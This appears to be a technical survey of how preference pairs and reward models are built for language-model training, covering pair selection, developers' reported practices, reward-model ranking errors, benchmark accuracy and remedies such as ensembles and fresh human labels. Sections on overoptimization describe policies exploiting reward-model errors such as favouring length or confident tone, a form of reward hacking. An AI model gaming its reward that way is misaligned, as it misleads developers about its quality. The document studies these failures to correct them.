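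DRTS and DeltaUCB gave slightly better policies than pairing the best and worst of 30 responses, while judging only 2 responses per prompt. For the reward model, DeltaUCB was also ahead, but DRTS was slightly behind. Judging fewer responses saves a lot of money when people do the judging, but almost none when a reward model scores each response for a small fraction of a cent, especially since all the methods except the Qwen pairing drew on responses that the 30 models had already generated. The developer can score every response and then use the scores to choose pairs. The experiments with μ and σ address which scored pairs the policy learns most from.

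In ActiveUltraFeedback, using the best and worst of 30 responses worked well, although using the best and worst of 60 or more had failed when they all came from a single policy. Besides being shorter, the lists of 30 came from different models, so the worst response may be an ordinary answer from a weak model. The worst of several hundred attempts by one policy is more likely to be highly unusual. ActiveUltraFeedback also took all its labels from an LLM judge, so it does not show how well its methods would work with people, who disagree with one another more.

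### What developers report doing

Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Developers of open models publish more. The table includes two technical reports from 2026, along with Melikidze and colleagues' descriptions of four earlier models.

| Model | Source of the responses | Labeler | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | Four from the policy before DPO | gpt-oss-120b as LLM judge | Highest score against lowest |
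| Index SLM (writing tasks) | Sampled model responses | Reward model trained in-house | Formed from the scored responses |
| Olmo 3, SmolLM3 | A large and a small model from one family | None | Large model's response preferred |
| Tulu 3, Olmo 2 | A pool of different models | LLM judge | One preferred and one rejected response |

Only Index SLM's developers used a trained reward model. They trained the policy with DPO for one epoch on more than 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 covers 272,000 prompts.

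The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers handled ties, which are common when a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. If several responses shared the lowest score, the developers used up to two of them as rejected responses for the same preferred one. For safety prompts, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, they made a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and at least one point more than the worst. A prompt with four unsafe answers produced no pair, so the policy was not trained to prefer the least unsafe one.

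The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason to use a policy's own responses. Its developers considered using human-written refusals as the preferred responses to unsafe requests, but the policy assigned such text very low probability. Training toward it made the policy refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on refusals that the policy had generated itself did not have these side effects.

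According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3's developers trained the model to improve its reasoning first on other models' responses and then on its own, the same order that worked for Zephyr. However, they fine-tuned it directly on the responses instead of ranking them.

LLM-jp-4's lists of four responses are about as long as those for which Xiao and colleagues still got good results by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. In lists that short, the lowest-scoring response is usually an ordinary weak one, so a developer does not need a special rule for choosing the rejected response.

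## Errors in reward-model rankings and how they are corrected

People disagree about which of two responses is better, so a reward model that sometimes disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. People's preferences also depend on how they are asked. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of human judgment on responses from the same model. In one task, annotators rated each response from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. A response rated 5 should beat one rated 4, but in 58% of 500 comparisons the ratings and the direct choices gave different results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as an LLM judge, the figure was 59.4%.

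In some of the conflicts between ratings and direct comparisons, two responses received the same rating but one won the direct comparison. Tied ratings are common because about 80% of the responses received a 5, 6 or 7. Annotators also saw the conflicting pairs as closer in quality than the consistent ones. But some conflicts arose because annotators gave higher ratings to denser responses and preferred more accurate ones in direct comparisons.

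On direct comparisons, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 60.5% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A reward model that matches 70% of human choices may therefore be close to the limit set by human agreement on one task and well below it on another.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

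Suppose a labeler picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and different labelers make their mistakes independently. The majority of five labelers is then right 84% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. More labels reduce random error like this, but not systematic error, which the labelers share. For example, if all nine labelers favor longer responses, the majority makes the same mistakes as a single labeler would.

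A reward model's scores contain both random and systematic errors. Scoring a response again gives the same score, so repetition reduces neither kind. Over many prompts, random errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, but a systematic error, such as a preference for length, pushes it in the same direction on every prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways a reward model can come to favor longer answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the model may learn to reward length instead of information. Or longer answers may really be better throughout the training data, and the model extends this rule to lengths where it no longer holds. A reward model can come to favor a style, such as a confident tone, in the same two ways.

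The second way is an example of a broader problem with unfamiliar responses. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), reward models lack robustness mainly because they generalize poorly beyond their training data and don't always match human judgment. Training the policy makes this worse because it moves the policy toward responses unlike those that people compared.

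### Why the top-scored response looks better than it is

Even random errors in a reward model's scores bias the top of a ranking. The highest-scoring response usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because error raised its score, so its score overstates its quality on average.

Let S be the reward model's score and Q the true quality of a response. Assume that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

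$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; E$$

where E is a standard normal variable independent of S. Choosing the response with the highest score raises S but leaves the average of E at zero. If $m_K$ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{top}}] = \rho\, m_K, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{top}}] - \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{top}}] = (1-\rho)\, m_K$$

With ρ = 0.7, the top-scored response looks better than it is by 0.3 times the expected maximum:

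| Responses in the list | Expected top score | Its expected true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.92 | 0.82 |

A correlation of $\rho = 0.7$ is realistic. Under these assumptions, a reward model with that correlation orders a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 75%. The last column also shows how much quality the developer loses by choosing with this reward model instead of a perfect judge, whose choice would have expected quality $m_K$.

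The size of the overstatement depends on the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues write the score as true quality plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.7 then means that the noise has slightly more variance than the quality, and only 49% of the top response's lead in score reflects true quality. On that scale, the best of eight appears to be 2.03 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is still only 1.00 above.

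The overstatement grows with the length of the list, but the true quality of the top-ranked response grows too, so longer lists keep helping. This conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed, in which case very large errors almost never occur. Suppose that 1% of responses contain something the reward model overrates, such as effusive thanks, and that these responses score above every ordinary one. A list of eight has an 8% chance of including at least one of them, a list of 64 has a 47% chance, and a list of 200 has an 87% chance.

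If these responses are of average quality, the expected quality of the top-scored response peaks at about 1.07, for lists of 16 to 32 responses, then falls to 0.86 for 64 responses and 0.26 for 200. If they are one standard deviation worse than average, it falls to 0.39 for 64 responses and −0.61 for 200, so the top-scored of 200 responses is worse on average than a random one. Independent errors can also make quality fall if their tails are heavy enough. If quality is normally distributed but the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as a power of x, the highest scores in very long lists come mostly from the largest errors, and the expected quality of the top-scored response falls back toward average. With less heavy tails, expected quality may level off instead.

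### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Having people judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score of the policy's responses.

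One method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score from the smaller model. The distance that this moves the policy from its starting point depends only on n:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

It is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.20 for n = 8, 3.17 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

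where the second formula is for reinforcement learning with PPO, and α and β have different values for each method. The term with α describes the early gains, and the term with β describes how they erode. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

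If the reward model's errors had only been normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and fell less afterwards. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

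A larger policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from the starting policy. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty appeared more useful in the RRHF runs with live scoring, where the model gave sensible answers with it and empty ones without it, but those runs did not compare policies at equal distances.

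The design's main weakness is its use of one reward model in place of people. The reward model's errors may resemble those of the smaller models, and the experiment cannot detect a difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, updated the experiment to find how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons that train the reward model. In an idealized model where the quality of responses is normal with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

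$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here D is the distance the policy may move, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. A small D limits how much the policy can gain. Once D exceeds about ln(pM), the gain is limited by how many relevant responses the comparisons cover, so increasing D further adds no gain and risks overoptimization.

In one experiment, researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its labels, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they found the highest gold score as the number of responses ranked, n, varied up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The formula still fitted well when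 random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

By this formula, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons gives about three quarters of the gain from doubling it from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many new labels. The formula's exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns, since ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels. With 600 comparisons, the reward model had seen only two prompts. The researchers didn't train any policies or use human preferences.

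DPO-like methods use the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) that found the same rise and fall in these methods. According to Zhong and colleagues, the implicit rewards derived from the policy's probabilities generally predict preferences less well than a reward model trained for the purpose.

### Accuracy at picking the best response

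In older tests, a reward model picks the better of two responses. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), it picks from one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Most of the 1,865 prompts came from real users and had not appeared in other tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

The table shows the accuracy of four of the scorers, in percent. The "On topic" category tests whether a scorer rejects responses that don't address the user's request.

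| Scorer | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | On topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (built on Llama) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B (built on Qwen3) | 75.5 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 |

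The judges are models from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Even the best reward model in the table chose a response that broke a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", in about a third of cases, so a developer can infer little about performance on a specific task from an average score.

The "Ties" category has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A scorer must rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a scorer fails this second test, a policy trained on its scores can gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by replacing a wrong answer with a correct one.

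In the other five categories, only the top response counts, so the scores don't measure whether the rest of the ranking is right. The responses also came mostly from 20 different models, and the researchers made sure each list had one correct response. Four samples from a single policy may all be correct or all be wrong, and they are usually harder to rank.

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains when they selected answers to programming and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues also report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. *Cheems* (2025) tested 26 open reward models by having each choose the best of 32 responses. Its human-labeled benchmark predicted the results better than versions labeled by GPT-4o. This is a reason to pay for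 human labels in a test set even when a model labels the training data.

The results of training are harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues found that performance with PPO could drop sharply unless the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score may not be the best one for training.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences that differ between users, compares its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies they produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the same order. The correlations for two other benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were compared, so the values are probably very imprecise.

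Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Let V be the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. They prove that the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$ as V shrinks toward zero.

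Four equally likely responses, listed from best to worst by true quality, might score 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 under reward model A and 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 under reward model B. A orders all six pairs correctly, and B gets one wrong. But B's scores have 820 times the variance, so if these lists were typical, the lower limit on training time would be about nine times higher for A. Multiplying A's scores by a constant wouldn't help if A already uses most of its range to separate ordinary responses from nonsense that the policy never writes.

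The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be a poor choice for another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a learned reward model could give better results than the true reward if its scores varied more. The proof covers reinforcement learning on scores and doesn't apply directly to losses that use only the order, such as DPO on ranked pairs.

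For those losses, a developer should measure accuracy on the current policy's responses, because accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. The position of the mistakes in the ranking also matters. If the policy trains only on the best and worst responses, swapping the middle two doesn't affect training, but swapping the top two may reinforce the wrong response, even though both mistakes reduce accuracy equally.

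### Discarding near-ties and allowing for wrong labels

The easiest remedy is to drop pairs with nearly equal scores. For the four responses with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a human judge would disagree with 24% of the labels on average. Dropping pairs less than 0.5 apart reduces this to 20% and removes one of the six pairs. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 reduces it to 17% and removes two.

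Mistakes on near-ties do relatively little harm. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* deliberately corrupted some of the training rankings in its experiments. One kind of corruption swapped the two neighboring responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows how well the trained Qwen3-8B policy's probabilities reproduced the original rankings of new lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

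| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Full-order loss | Robust full-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbors swapped in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Closest neighbors swapped in all lists | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response on top in all lists | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

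Swapping near-ties in every list reduced the full-order result by about a ninth, while putting the wrong response on top of every list reduced it by more than two thirds. Dropping near-ties therefore removes many errors, but mostly minor ones. It misses cases where the reward model scores a worse response much higher, for example because that response is long. It also discards more data as the policy improves, because more of the policy's responses are then about equally good.

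The last column shows a second remedy, the robust loss described earlier. It keeps every list and adds a term for the worst-case ranking, which is the policy's own order reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}(\text{worst-case ranking})$$

with λ = 0.05 in the table. It did slightly worse than the plain loss on uncorrupted rankings and better on all four kinds of corrupted rankings, but most of the gains were under 0.01. Raising λ to 0.10 gave worse results than the plain loss in every row.

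In another experiment, the policy sampled new lists during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses to the dataset's preferred ones. Without the robust term, going from two responses per list to four lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate from 25.0% to 23.8%. With λ = 0.05, the win rate was 27.7% with two responses and 28.9% with four. The best λ for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B was 0.02. The robust loss takes little extra computation and no extra scoring, so most of the added work is finding a good λ, which requires trustworthy test data. The loss makes the same allowance for error in every ranking and cannot identify which rankings are wrong.

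### Ranking the same list several times

LLM judges can rank the same responses differently each time, so repeating the ranking shows which lists they rank inconsistently. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) collected responses from seven models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each prompt's responses five times, shuffling them before each ranking. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came first all five times, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked responses came last all five times. Devine suggests that the inconsistently ranked lists contain responses of nearly equal quality, such as "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France".

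He measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W. If $R_i$ is the sum of a response's ranks over m rankings of K responses and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2 (K^3 - K)}$$

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Five random rankings give 0.2 on average, so a low positive value is not evidence of agreement.

Devine then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the best and worst response from each list, using either all the lists or only the most consistent ones. Training on the most consistent half worked as well as or better than training on the full set in five of the six languages tested, as judged by another GPT-4 model. This may be because the labels were more accurate or because the responses differed more clearly, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

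The method makes five judge calls per list and discards half the lists, so it uses ten calls for each list it keeps. It doesn't work for an ordinary scalar reward model, which gives a response the same score every time. Like the test for cycles, it can't detect a systematic error such as a preference for longer responses.

### Agreement among evaluators and ensembles

Another approach is to use several scorers and trust the labels on which they agree. If three scorers each order 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, all three agree on 37% of pairs, and 93% of those labels are correct.

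Now suppose that all three make the same mistake on 20% of pairs, perhaps because the worse response is longer, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each still has an accuracy of 70%. The shared mistakes raise agreement to 74% of pairs, but only 73% of the labels on which all three agree are correct.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version of this approach. Mistral-7B wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points. The researchers kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad example if all three were at most 4. They also required the scores to be close together.

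Only 1,871 of 54,236 responses (3.45%) passed. The policy then trained on these with KTO, a loss that uses individual responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. The table compares this run with other KTO runs on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 7.41 |
| Existing public preference data | 20,000 | 7.25 |
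| Random responses from the same pool | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Best responses by the helpfulness score alone | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| All three scores high or low, without the closeness rule | 4,297 | 7.24 |
| Full agreement rule | 1,871 | 7.50 |

All the other KTO runs made the starting policy worse, so much of the rule's benefit was avoiding harm. In GPT-4o's comparisons on 129 held-out prompts, the resulting policy also beat one trained with SimPO on 50.4% of prompts and lost on 27.1%. However, the policy's MT-Bench score on mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that this happened because the conciseness evaluator rejected long derivations. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the MT-Bench score did not improve.

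Removing the closeness rule more than doubled the dataset, which is hard to explain. The rule requires a variance below 2.5, and three scores between 7 and 10 can exceed that only in extreme cases such as 7, 7 and 10.

Each example kept required about 29 generated responses and 116 evaluator calls. All the evaluators were copies of one model, and Yao and colleagues warn that agreement within a model family is not the same as human validation. Changing the evaluator model had little effect on the trained policy, but different language models can also share a preference.

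An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models instead of discarding cases where the models disagree. If each score is true quality plus noise, averaging four models with independent errors raises the correlation with true quality from 0.70 to 0.89, and the expected quality of the best of eight responses from 1.00 to 1.27. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging four raises the correlation only to 0.78, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.81.

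A more cautious ensemble ranks each response by its lowest score. Suppose three reward models score one response 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and another 5.0, 0.4 and 1.5. The second response is higher by average, 2.3 to 2.0, but the first is higher by lowest score, 1.9 to 0.4. This guards against errors that only one model makes, but it can reject an unusual response that only one model scores correctly.

Coste et al. (2024) and Eisenstein et al. (2023), both cited by Aouad et al., found in experiments that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein et al. also found that ensembles do not eliminate it. Running four models costs four times as much as running one, which is still little when scoring 480,000 responses costs \$24. Training all four on the same human comparisons also adds little cost, but it makes them more likely to share errors.

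### Fresh human labels

None of these remedies can detect an error that all the scorers share. Near-tie filters, repeated rankings, agreement rules and ensembles use only the scorers' outputs, and robust training uses only the recorded ranking and the policy's scores. If every scorer consistently scores a long, wrong answer far above a short, correct one, the filters will keep the incorrect label.

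A developer who suspects a particular error can correct for it directly. Zhong and colleagues list length-controlled rewards among the standard remedies. The simplest version subtracts a small amount from the score for each extra token. But it also penalizes answers that need to be long, and it doesn't help with errors nobody has thought of.

To find unknown errors, a developer needs judgments from a source other than the reward models, usually people who compare the current policy's responses. The developer can then use these labels to train a new reward model on the kinds of responses that the old one no longer scores reliably.

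Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Using k stages instead of a single reward model adds βd ln k. Two stages add 0.69βd, and four stages add twice that. The new labels reduce the loss from unfamiliar responses but do not remove the selection effect from random error, which is part of α. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up.

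Each refresh costs far more than the other remedies. At \$1.30 per comparison, 20,000 new comparisons cost \$26,000. A developer can first check whether a refresh is necessary by having people compare 400 responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one. This costs \$520 and measures the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the reward model's average score has risen since the earlier version but people don't prefer the new responses, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

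Human labels can't reveal errors that the labelers share. Gao and colleagues note that labelers may choose responses that only appear to do what they want. If labelers consistently mistake a confident answer for a correct one, a new reward model trained on their labels will learn the same preference. Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators had to test code and check facts with a search engine, which makes such mistakes less likely but makes each label more expensive.
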